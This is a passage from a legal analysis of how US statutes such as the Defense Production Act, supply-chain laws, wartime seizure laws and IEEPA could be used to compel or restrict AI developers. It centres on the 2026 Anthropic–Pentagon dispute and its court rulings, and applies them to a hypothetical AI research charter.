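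Anthropic refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic." The State Department, the Treasury and other agencies began cutting off Claude within days. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

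The administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat by February 27, according to *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026). No one reported a DPA order that month, and in its August ruling, the California court still described the DPA only as something Hegseth had threatened to use. Therefore, no court has decided whether the act could have overridden Anthropic's limits.

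### The reasons on each side

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in either use that Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon objected to a private company deciding which lawful missions could use a tool the military relied on.

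To explain his concern, Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. In a March 2 memorandum, he argued that AI models are opaque and easy to manipulate, so the Pentagon would be operating a "black box" supplied by a company it could not trust.

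Some people outside the Pentagon shared part of this concern. Endrias and Rozenshtein thought the designation was unlawful but accepted that a vendor able to restrict uses during a military operation creates a single point of failure. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the California court had given too little weight to the uncertainty such a vendor creates.

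Amodei defended Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for it and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that a promise to follow the law would not protect Americans enough, because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and said the limits "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making," as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

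Anthropic told the court that removing the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded." A chartered program would make a similar argument, but the DPA rules don't list a company's founding purpose among the grounds for refusing an order.

### Supplying the same model without the limits

In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, published the day after the February meeting, Alan Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, distinguished two demands the Pentagon might make. The milder demand was for the existing version of Claude without the contractual limits. Anthropic would not have had to change the model, because the usage policy was only a contract. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

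The government's best argument relies on the DPA's allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. On this reading, Claude is an existing service, and removing the usage limits is a condition of its allocation.

The government could also have sent a rated order and argued that it was buying the same product on different terms. Anthropic could have relied on the exception for a supplier's regular terms of sale, because the two limits had always been in its terms for the Pentagon. The government might have replied that these terms were negotiable, since Anthropic had already placed fewer restrictions on the Pentagon than on its commercial customers and had allowed it to use Claude for offensive cyber operations. The Commerce Department could also have withdrawn the exception.

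Anthropic could have argued against either route that the limits were part of the service. It offered no one a version of Claude without them, so the Pentagon was asking for a new product. Baker argued in his study of the act that if Congress wanted to make companies supply products they don't ordinarily sell, it should have said so clearly. The major questions doctrine supports the same conclusion. Under that doctrine, courts look for clear words from Congress before reading a vague statute as granting a major power. The Supreme Court had just ruled against the administration's emergency tariffs, and Rozenshtein thought that courts might be similarly skeptical here. But he pointed out that the DPA clearly authorizes some compulsion, so the doctrine would help Anthropic less if the demand was close to ordinary priority access.

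Charlie Bullock, who had earlier analyzed how the DPA applies to AI, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk," according to Rozenshtein. Rozenshtein thought the broad allocation language arguably favored the government, though it is largely untested.

Commerce's limits on allocation would have been another obstacle, because Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from." The government would have had to explain why it needed to allocate Claude in particular, or change the rules.

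In the example charter, the private laboratory could make Anthropic's argument only if it put the ban on weapons work in the terms it offers every customer. A ban found only in its contract with the agency would not be a regular term of sale.

### Retraining the model to remove its safeguards

The Pentagon could also have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain tasks. Rozenshtein thought this looked much more like a demand for a new product. The DPA's definition of "services" would have given the government some support, because it includes the development of a critical technology item. The government could have called retraining such a service and pointed out that Anthropic already supplied Claude Gov, its models for national security users. Anthropic could have answered that it had never sold a model without these safeguards, and relied on the exception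 for services that a supplier doesn't perform. Rozenshtein doubted that courts would accept the government's reading, especially under the major questions doctrine.

The closest precedent Rozenshtein found was the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that courts use to fill gaps in their other powers. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused the request because it would have given the government "authority that Congress chose not to confer." In the DPA, Congress expressly gave the president power to compel companies, so the Pentagon would have had a stronger case against Anthropic than the FBI had against Apple. Even so, Rozenshtein thought courts might balk at forcing a company to build something fundamentally at odds with its own product.

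Retraining also raises a First Amendment question. If a developer's training choices are editorial decisions, like a publisher's choice of articles, an order to remove Claude's safeguards would compel Anthropic to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that principle goes. The government could answer that a model is a working tool, and that changing it for the Pentagon's own use wouldn't make Anthropic say anything to the public. Rozenshtein considered the question unsettled.

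The example agency probably couldn't use this argument, because the First Amendment protects private speakers from the government and the agency is part of the government. The private laboratory and the nonprofit in the variant could raise it.

### Exclusion under the supply-chain laws

The Pentagon had threatened to use the DPA to force Anthropic to supply Claude. It instead used a supply-chain designation, which excludes a company's products from government systems and also puts pressure on companies that want government business.

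Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress created the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, after becoming concerned in 2010 that global supply chains had left military computer systems open to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Endrias and Rozenshtein found only one earlier public use of these powers, a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. They knew of no designation of an American company.

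| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Notice to the company | The statute requires none | Normally 30 days, with a chance to respond |
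| Court that reviewed the designation | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result for Anthropic | Won in August 2026 | Lost in September 2026 |

In his February 27 announcement, Hegseth went further than either law allows by telling military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, both major Pentagon contractors, provide Anthropic's cloud computing, so the company could have lost the compute it needs to operate. When the government wanted comparable restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei, Congress had to pass a law. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for this instruction to contractors.

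A boycott of this kind would also be the greater danger to the example charter. The agency does no weapons work and would lose little if the Pentagon refused to buy its models, but it can't train models without the cloud company. The cloud company and the laboratory might each choose their military contracts over the agency's.

### The California rulings

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation. The injunction left the Pentagon free to switch lawfully to another AI supplier. The government appealed on April 2, but the appeals court paused that case at both sides' request, pending the ruling in Washington.

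On August 27, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for publicly criticizing the government. The government argued it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. But Lin found no discussion of a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public, although the limits had been in place for two years. Michael had written in a memorandum that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

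Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by acting without giving it notice or a chance to respond. She found that § 3252 covers covert sabotage by an adversary, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. Hegseth had not followed the statute's procedure either. He had not explained why milder measures would fail, and the risk assessment had come from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, instead of the under secretary for intelligence.

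The DPA threat counted against the government because Hegseth had proposed to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. Lin took this as evidence that officials didn't believe the company would sabotage its model. By August the government had also stopped relying on its original claim that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation. Anthropic had given evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it couldn't access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

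Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using its products. The judgment also allows the Pentagon to end its contracts with the company by lawful means. Lin did not decide Anthropic's separate theories about discrimination based on content or viewpoint, and the case involved no forced retraining. Her decision protects a developer from punishment for what it says in public, so a company that refused the Pentagon's terms without publicity would find the decision harder to use.

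### The Washington rulings

The second lawsuit, over § 4713, went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8, three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They sped up the schedule because they thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But the United States was then at war with Iran, and they gave more weight to the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict," as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

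On September 25, the same judges upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude within the meaning of § 4713 when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority did not read that word as requiring a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, which concerned a different statute.

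The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. It treated gaps in the Pentagon's procedure as harmless because earlier notice would not have changed Hegseth's decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions," as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

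The majority's reading could affect a chartered program more than the California ruling does. If the laboratory trained the agency's models to refuse weapons work, the Pentagon could cite that training as a reason to keep the models out of its systems and its contractors' military work, even if the laboratory had openly explained it. The agency could still keep clause 1, but a laboratory that complied with it could lose defense contracts.

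Together, the two decisions let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. They don't allow a government-wide ban or a boycott of Anthropic's private business. On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign suppliers into one that could reach any contractor. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

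### Pressure without an order

Rozenshtein pointed out in February that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone changed companies' behavior. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. They may have agreed more because of the value of the contracts than out of fear of the DPA, which Hegseth raised only with Anthropic as far as the public record shows.

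The day after the ban, OpenAI announced a classified contract and said it included three limits, two of them much like Anthropic's. But Endrias and Rozenshtein noted that the published wording might tie OpenAI's limits only to existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government can change. A charter that banned only "unlawful" military uses would have the same weakness.

Anthropic did not give in, although it estimated that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A nonprofit that depended on one federal grant would find it much harder to resist.

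A formal DPA order would have put Anthropic under more pressure because of the criminal penalties. Bullock thought the company would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can take days. Those days could matter more than the final ruling for the laboratory in the example charter. If it had to hand over the model weights in the meantime, the Pentagon could copy them before a judge decided whether the order was lawful.

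## Seizing plants and transferring civilian agencies to the military

The Pentagon threatened to make Anthropic supply its model, but it did not threaten to take over the company's property. The Defense Production Act of 1950 once also allowed the president to do that. Title II let him requisition equipment, materials and facilities that were urgently needed for defense and unavailable on fair terms, but Congress let the title lapse in 1953. The Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 because no statute authorized it, so a president who wants to take over a data center today needs another statute.

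Several seizure laws are still in force, but Congress wrote them for factories, mines and telephone lines. They cover a chip factory much more clearly than a data center, and they probably do not cover model weights.

### Compulsory orders under the Selective Service Act

The Selective Service Act of 1948, best known for the military draft, also lets the president place compulsory orders with industry. It is one of the laws that would support priority ratings if the DPA lapsed. Unlike today's DPA, it lets the government take over the plant of a company that doesn't fill such an order.

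*Utilization of industry*, a section of the U.S. Code, lets the president place mandatory orders with companies without a war or declared emergency. The president must determine that prompt delivery is in the interest of national security, and Congress must have authorized the purchase of the goods exclusively for the armed forces or for the Atomic Energy Commission, whose weapons work the Energy Department now does. The company must give the order whatever precedence the president sets. If it fails to deliver on time, or to supply the right goods at the agreed price, the president can take "immediate possession" of the plant and have any government agency run it. The government pays fair compensation for the goods and rent for the plant. An executive who willfully disobeys can get three years in prison, compared with one year under the DPA.

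The president must notify the armed services committees of any order above $25 million and wait 60 days while Congress is in session, during which either house can reject the order. Adjournments of more than three days don't count toward the 60, so the wait could easily last longer than two months. The one-house veto has the same defect as the one the Supreme Court struck down in *Chadha*, though the notice and waiting period might survive without it. An order for AI hardware could easily exceed $25 million, so the Pentagon would probably prefer a rated order under the DPA, which has no such delay.

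The act covers "articles or materials" and any "plant, mine, or other facility" that produces them or could readily convert to producing them. A company that makes chips or servers fits this description. The example charter's cloud company sells computing time, which is a service, and the act doesn't mention services. The government could argue that a trained model is an article and that a data center is the facility that produces it. But in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a tariff law meant material things and did not include digital files sent from abroad. A court could read the 1948 act the same way, especially because the word appears there alongside plants and mines.

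The act also lets the secretary of defense require every steel producer to set aside a percentage of its output for military orders, and the president can seize the plants of producers that refuse. Congress has not written a similar rule for AI chips.

### Factory seizure in wartime

Another seizure power, section 4882 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Industrial mobilization*, applies "in time of war or when war is imminent." It was section 2538 until it was renumbered in 2022. The president can order necessary products or materials, through the head of any department, from anyone able to make them. If the owner of a suitable plant refuses to put the order first, to make the goods, or to sell them at a price the department considers reasonable, the government can take the plant immediately. The owner is entitled to a fair rent. Disobedience carries up to three years in prison.

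This section has no 60-day wait and isn't limited to goods that Congress authorized only for the armed forces. It doesn't say that Congress must declare war, and it doesn't define "imminent," so a president could argue that a conflict like the 2026 fighting with Iran was enough.

The government's power to seize is narrower than its power to order. It can seize only a plant that manufactures arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces," or that could readily do so. To seize the cloud company's data center, the government would have to argue that training or running a model is manufacturing. The power to order covers "products or materials," and software is a product in everyday speech. The government could therefore order the private laboratory to supply a copy of the weights, with prison as the penalty for refusal, even if a court would not let it seize the data center.

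Two related laws cover other parts of the supply chain. The U.S. Code section *Procurement of ships and material during war* lets the president take over all or part of a factory that refuses orders for ships or war material for the Navy. Another section lets the president take possession of a federally licensed hydroelectric project to make munitions or for "any other purpose involving the safety of the United States." The government must pay for using the project and eventually return it. An AI program whose data center relied on that project for electricity could lose its power supply while the data center stayed in private hands.

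### Control of radio and wire communications

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606) gives the president separate powers over radio and wire communications. The president can use the radio power after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency, but can use the wire power only after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States. Under either power, the president can close a station or facility, have its equipment removed, or let a federal department use or control it.

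Congress added the wire power in January 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor. It expires six months after the war or threat ends. Congress can set an earlier date by concurrent resolution, although *Chadha* makes the validity of such a resolution doubtful. The radio power has no fixed end date. Under both powers, the president decides how much compensation is due when the government uses or controls a facility. An owner who disagrees receives 75 percent of that amount and can sue for more.

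Neither power mentions computers. FEMA's *Section 706 of 47 U.S.C. 606, Priority Communications* describes the section as the basis for rules on how radio, television and cellular companies help deliver government warnings. The president can close or take over only radio stations and certain devices that could serve as navigation aids, so emitting some electromagnetic radiation, as computers do, is not enough.

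The power over wire communication comes closer to covering a data center. The Communications Act's definition of wire communication includes the facilities and services incidental to a transmission, so a data center's fiber links and routers probably qualify. The chips that train a model mostly compute and don't carry messages for anyone, so treating them as communications equipment would stretch the definition. But the government could stop the program's work without taking the chips, by closing the network links that the agency's researchers, including the foreign scientists working from abroad, use to reach the machines. The section gives the government no right to copy model weights, although officials who controlled the facility could copy them more easily.

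### Government use of patents and copyrights

Even in peacetime, the government can use a patented invention without the owner's permission or advance notice. Under *Patent and copyright cases*, 28 U.S.C. 1498, the owner's remedy is to sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation." The same rule applies when a contractor uses the invention for the government with its authorization or consent. Knowledge Ecology International's *History of 28 USC 1498, as reported in Zoltek Corp v US* quotes the Supreme Court's explanation that Congress wanted to free contractors "entirely from liability of every kind" for patent infringement in government work.

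If the private laboratory patented a training method it developed with its own money, a weapons manufacturer could still use the method on a Pentagon contract. The laboratory could not stop or sue the manufacturer and would have to seek payment from the government. A nonprofit or small company that wins such a case can usually recover reasonable legal fees as well, unless the court finds that the government's position was substantially justified. If federal money paid for the invention, the government probably already has a license under the Bayh-Dole Act and would owe nothing more.

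Section 1498 also covers copyrights and mask works, which are the layouts of chip circuits. It fits model weights less well. It is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, so the laboratory would probably rely on keeping them secret, and the section doesn't mention trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment can protect trade secrets as property, so the laboratory might still claim compensation if the government took the weights. But section 1498 doesn't help the government get a copy of the weights, so it would need a contract or a power such as section 4882.

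### Civilian agencies that the president can put under military control

All these laws deal with private property. Congress has also written military transfer into the statutes of several civilian agencies, on quite different terms.

| Agency | Who decides | Trigger | What changes | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast Guard | The president, or Congress in a declaration of war | None if the president directs it | The whole service operates under the Navy | When the president orders it back |
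| Public Health Service commissioned corps | The president | War, or a proclaimed emergency involving national defense | Its uniformed health officers become a military service | With the war or emergency, or earlier if the president chooses |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | The president | A "sufficient national emergency" in the president's judgment | Ships, equipment, stations and officers move to a military department | When the president thinks the emergency is over |
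| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The president | War | Any duty, power, activity or facility can move to the secretary of defense | The statute sets no end |

The president has the most freedom to transfer the Coast Guard, which is normally part of the Department of Homeland Security. Federal law lets the president place it under the Navy at any time, even without a war or an emergency. Before 2006, a declaration of war also moved it automatically, but now a declaration does so only if Congress directs it in the text. President Roosevelt moved the Coast Guard to the Navy on November 1, 1941, five weeks before Pearl Harbor, and it returned to civilian control at the start of 1946.

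The NOAA power dates to a law of May 1917, a few weeks after the United States entered the First World War. The U.S. Code section *Cooperation with and transfer to military departments* lets the president transfer equipment and officers to the military and leave the rest of the agency in the Commerce Department. The section doesn't define "equipment," which could easily include computers. If the example charter contained a similar clause, the president could give the Pentagon any machines the agency owned and leave its scientists in a civilian agency without them. The example agency rents its compute from a cloud company, so a transfer of equipment alone might not include those machines.

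The FAA clause in the U.S. Code goes further and lets the president transfer the agency's employees, property and records along with its functions. In 1964, President Johnson told officials to plan for the agency's "probable transfer" in a war. Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 11161* (1964) says the FAA would stay intact, but its administrator would answer to the secretary of defense. The secretary could also have operating units placed directly under military commanders. The order also required arrangements to meet essential defense needs in an emergency short of war, when the statute doesn't allow a transfer.

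Such a change can last for years after the fighting ends. Truman declared the Public Health Service's commissioned corps a military service in June 1945, during the war with Japan. According to a history from the National Library of Medicine, the order applied "during the period of the present war," which did not officially end until the peace treaty with Japan took effect on April 28, 1952. The notes to the U.S. Code section *Use of Service in time of war or emergency* show that Truman then issued a new order keeping the officers under military law until June 1 and extended it three times, finally to July 3, nearly seven years after the fighting had ended. In 1956 Congress widened the power, so a president can now use it in a proclaimed emergency involving national defense as well as in a war.

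None of these clauses applies to the example agency. But the agency could cite them to argue that a president needs Congress's permission to move it to the Pentagon, since Congress would have had little reason to grant the power agency by agency if presidents already had it. The government could reply that the clauses mainly settle practical matters such as funding and military discipline. The agency's argument seems stronger when it relies on the FAA and NOAA statutes, which expressly provide that the president "may transfer" people and property.

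In a major war, Congress might quickly remove this protection. The Overman Act of 1918 let President Wilson move functions between agencies for the rest of the First World War. Congress gave Roosevelt a similar power in the First War Powers Act, which he signed 11 days after Pearl Harbor. Both laws were temporary, but a similar new law could cover an AI agency without naming it.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

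The closest precedent for the example agency is the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that Congress put in charge of nuclear technology in 1946, after the army had run the wartime bomb project. On December 31, 1946, Truman transferred the government's fissionable material, atomic weapons and production facilities to the commission through Executive Order 9816 (reprinted in the U.S. Code). The act that created the commission also required private owners to give up their fissionable material (the section is reproduced by the National Academies Press).

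Although the commission was under civilian control, it built the country's atomic weapons, and Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) shows that a member of the armed forces had to direct its Division of Military Application. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the president could order the commission to hand over fissionable material or weapons to the military for whatever use he thought national defense required. He could do this without a war, an emergency or a vote of Congress.

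In April 1951, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to give the Air Force the nuclear cores for nine bombs. Over the next decade, presidents put most of the nuclear stockpile in military custody. The president can still order such transfers under *Authority of Commission*, a section of the U.S. Code that now names the Department of Defense as the recipient.

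Congress set a stricter condition for private companies, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed to run nuclear plants under license. Under section 108 of the act, which appears in U.S. Code's *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency*, the commission gains emergency powers once Congress declares a war or national emergency. It can then suspend a license, take back special nuclear material such as plutonium, or order a licensed plant to operate, and it can enter the plant to do either of the last two. The government must pay just compensation for any damage caused by taking back material or operating a plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over reactor licensing, repeats these powers in eCFR's *Suspension and operation in war or national emergency*.

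But section 108 applies only when *Congress* declares a war or national emergency, so a presidential declaration under the National Emergencies Act would not be enough. Congress last declared war in 1942. The private licensee is therefore better protected than the civilian commission was, because the government cannot take the licensee's material until Congress acts. An AI charter modeled on the 1946 act would let the president order the agency to hand over its weights at any time, while one modeled on section 108 would require Congress to declare a war or national emergency first.

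### NASA's defense exception

Congress took a different approach when it created NASA in 1958. The National Aeronautics and Space Act puts a civilian agency in charge of the government's space activities, except those "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons systems, military operations or national defense. The Pentagon runs those activities, including the research they need. If it is unclear whether an activity is civilian or military, the president decides.

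This choice has sometimes favored civilian agencies. In August 1958, President Eisenhower gave NASA responsibility for human spaceflight, although the Air Force had its own plans to put a person in orbit. Reconnaissance satellites stayed with defense and intelligence agencies.

A similar exception in an AI charter would give the president more discretion, because the same model can often do both civilian and military work. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital protect its network or help the military break into an enemy's. The president could call further work on it primarily a defense activity and assign it to the Pentagon without declaring an emergency or amending the charter. NASA's statute also lists sharing discoveries of military value with defense agencies as an objective. The text of the example charter is stricter than NASA's statute, since clause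 1 bans weapons work and clause 3 reserves the models for civilian users.

### Orders between agencies under the Economy Act

The Pentagon may be able to get the work done by paying the agency, without seizing or transferring anything. The Economy Act of 1932 lets one federal agency order goods or services from another and pay the actual cost. The ordering agency must have the money available, and it must decide that the order is in the government's best interest and that a private company could not do the work as conveniently or cheaply. The other agency must be able to fill the order itself or through a contractor.

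If the Pentagon wanted a model that plans fuel deliveries, it could order one from the example agency even without an emergency. The condition about private companies might be hard to meet, since many of them sell AI models, but the Pentagon itself decides whether it is met. The Economy Act doesn't require the agency to accept. In practice, though, the president could tell the director to take the order, and the director would need a reason in the charter to refuse.

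Clause 1 might not provide one, because planning fuel deliveries is not clearly weapons work. Clause 3 is more useful, because the Pentagon is not a civilian user. The Economy Act lets agencies buy from each other, but it doesn't cancel the limits Congress put on the seller. In the nonprofit variant, the Pentagon could not use the Economy Act, because the program is not a federal agency. The Pentagon could offer the nonprofit a contract, but the board could decline it.

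An agency short of money might welcome such orders. The Energy Department's national laboratories already do paid work for the Pentagon, and the Genesis Mission could use military orders to make up for money that Congress has not appropriated.

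## Blocking foreign partners and transactions under IEEPA and export law

The seizure and transfer laws concern property and agencies inside the United States. But scientists abroad take part in the example agency's research, and a foreign university might help pay for it. A president can cut those ties under IEEPA after declaring an emergency. Export-control law doesn't require an emergency, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used it to keep one AI company's foreign employees from using the company's newest models without a license.

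### How the president uses IEEPA

Before using the powers in the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. A new threat requires a new declaration, but presidents can define a threat broadly. In August 2020, President Trump acted against TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, under an emergency he had declared in May 2019 over foreign technology suppliers in general.

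Once an emergency exists, the president can investigate, block, regulate, "direct and compel" or prohibit almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest." If a foreign university has put $20 million for a joint project with the agency into an American bank, and the president blocks the university's property, the bank must freeze the money. The university still owns it, but no one can spend it or send it back without a license from the Treasury Department, which runs most IEEPA sanctions. The order would normally also ban services to or from the university, so the university's scientists would have to stop work on the project. IEEPA protects anyone who complies in good faith, so the university could not successfully sue the bank.

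Many sanctions orders exempt official federal business, including work by contractors and grantees. To stop the agency's project, a president would have to leave out that exemption or instruct the agency to end the partnership. None of the four clauses in the example charter protects foreign participation.

The penalties are much heavier than under the DPA. The U.S. Congress' *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2018), an official compilation of the law, sets the maximum civil penalty at the greater of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction. The government adjusts the $250,000 for inflation. If the private laboratory accepted the $20 million without a license, it could owe $40 million, even for an honest mistake. A willful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

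### Confiscation, and the limits on domestic use

In 2001 Congress added a power to confiscate foreign property, which applies only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked by a foreign country or foreign nationals. The president can then take ownership of property belonging to any foreign person, organization or country that he determines planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. President George W. Bush used this power in March 2003 to take about $1.7 billion in frozen Iraqi government assets. In a war with Iran, a president could use it to take Iranian state money from a joint project, but not an American laboratory's model weights or an American cloud company's chips.

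The other IEEPA powers also require a foreign interest, but courts have not read that condition narrowly. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court let the government freeze an Illinois charity's assets because foreigners could have a beneficial interest in property that an American corporation legally owned. The nonprofit variant could face the same argument if it held money for research abroad.

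The government can freeze assets while it is still investigating. In 2006, the Treasury did this to KindHearts, an Ohio charity it suspected of links to Hamas. A federal judge ruled in 2009 that the government had violated the charity's constitutional rights by acting without a warrant or adequate notice, but by then its money had been frozen for three years. A nonprofit AI program might not survive a freeze of even a few months, because it would have to keep paying for staff and compute.

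### *Learning Resources v. Trump*

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. President Trump had declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and used the act to put tariffs on imports from nearly every country.

The government based the tariffs on the president's power under IEEPA to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that the act doesn't mention tariffs or duties, and that the government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. He added that no earlier president had used IEEPA for tariffs in its half century.

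Of the six justices in the majority, only Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, and they refused to exempt emergency statutes from it. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed about tariffs but thought the ordinary reading of the text was enough. Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, and argued against applying the doctrine to foreign affairs. A company challenging a new use of IEEPA therefore can't count on five votes for the doctrine. Its better argument may be that the text doesn't grant the power the president claims.

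The decision does little to help the foreign university in the example. Roberts listed blocking imports and prohibiting transactions among the normal uses of IEEPA, and the Court declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate importation. A president who charged foreign companies a fee for using American AI models would have a weaker legal case, because the fee would raise revenue much as a tariff does.

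The ruling also makes it harder to use IEEPA's words "direct and compel" to force production, as the government can under the DPA. Suppose a foreign university co-owned the agency's model, and the president ordered the private laboratory to retrain it for the Pentagon. The government could cite the university's interest in the model, but Roberts described IEEPA's powers as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce." An order to produce a military model for the American government does neither of these things. Congress dealt with compelled production in the DPA, so a court would have good reason not to find the same power in IEEPA.

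### The TikTok rulings and informational materials

IEEPA also doesn't let the president regulate, "directly or indirectly," personal communications that don't transfer anything of value. The same limit protects the import and export of "information or informational materials" in any format, including publications, films, photographs and CD-ROMs. Congress added the exception for informational materials in 1988, after the government had seized books and magazines from embargoed countries, and broadened it in 1994.

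The Commerce Department tested the exceptions in 2020, when it tried to ban TikTok. It told app stores to stop distributing the app and hosting companies to stop supporting it, but did not forbid people to post videos. It then argued that it was regulating only business transactions. Three people who made TikTok videos sued, and on October 30 a federal judge in Pennsylvania blocked the ban. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *TikTok Creators Win Injunction Halting Trump Administration TikTok Ban* (2021), she found that the videos were similar to the films and artworks listed in the statute.

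On December 7, 2020, a second judge reached the same result in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. He also rejected the government's argument that messages on the app fell outside the personal communications exception because they were valuable to TikTok. The exception depends on whether the people communicating transfer something of value to each other. On this reading, a foreign scientist's friendly email to the agency would be protected, but a paid report probably would not.

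The Pennsylvania judge looked at the ban's effect on the exchange of information, while the Washington judge looked at the government's purpose. He found that the ban aimed to stop both propaganda coming into the United States and users' data going to China. He compared it to shutting down the New York Times, which the government might be able to do because the paper was smuggling drugs, but not to stop the news, even by cutting off the paper's ink suppliers or internet host.

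Under the Washington test, a president could freeze the foreign university's money to punish its government, even if this led to fewer joint papers, but an order meant to stop the papers would be unlawful. The Pennsylvania test would protect the agency more, because a court could consider how much research the order suppressed.

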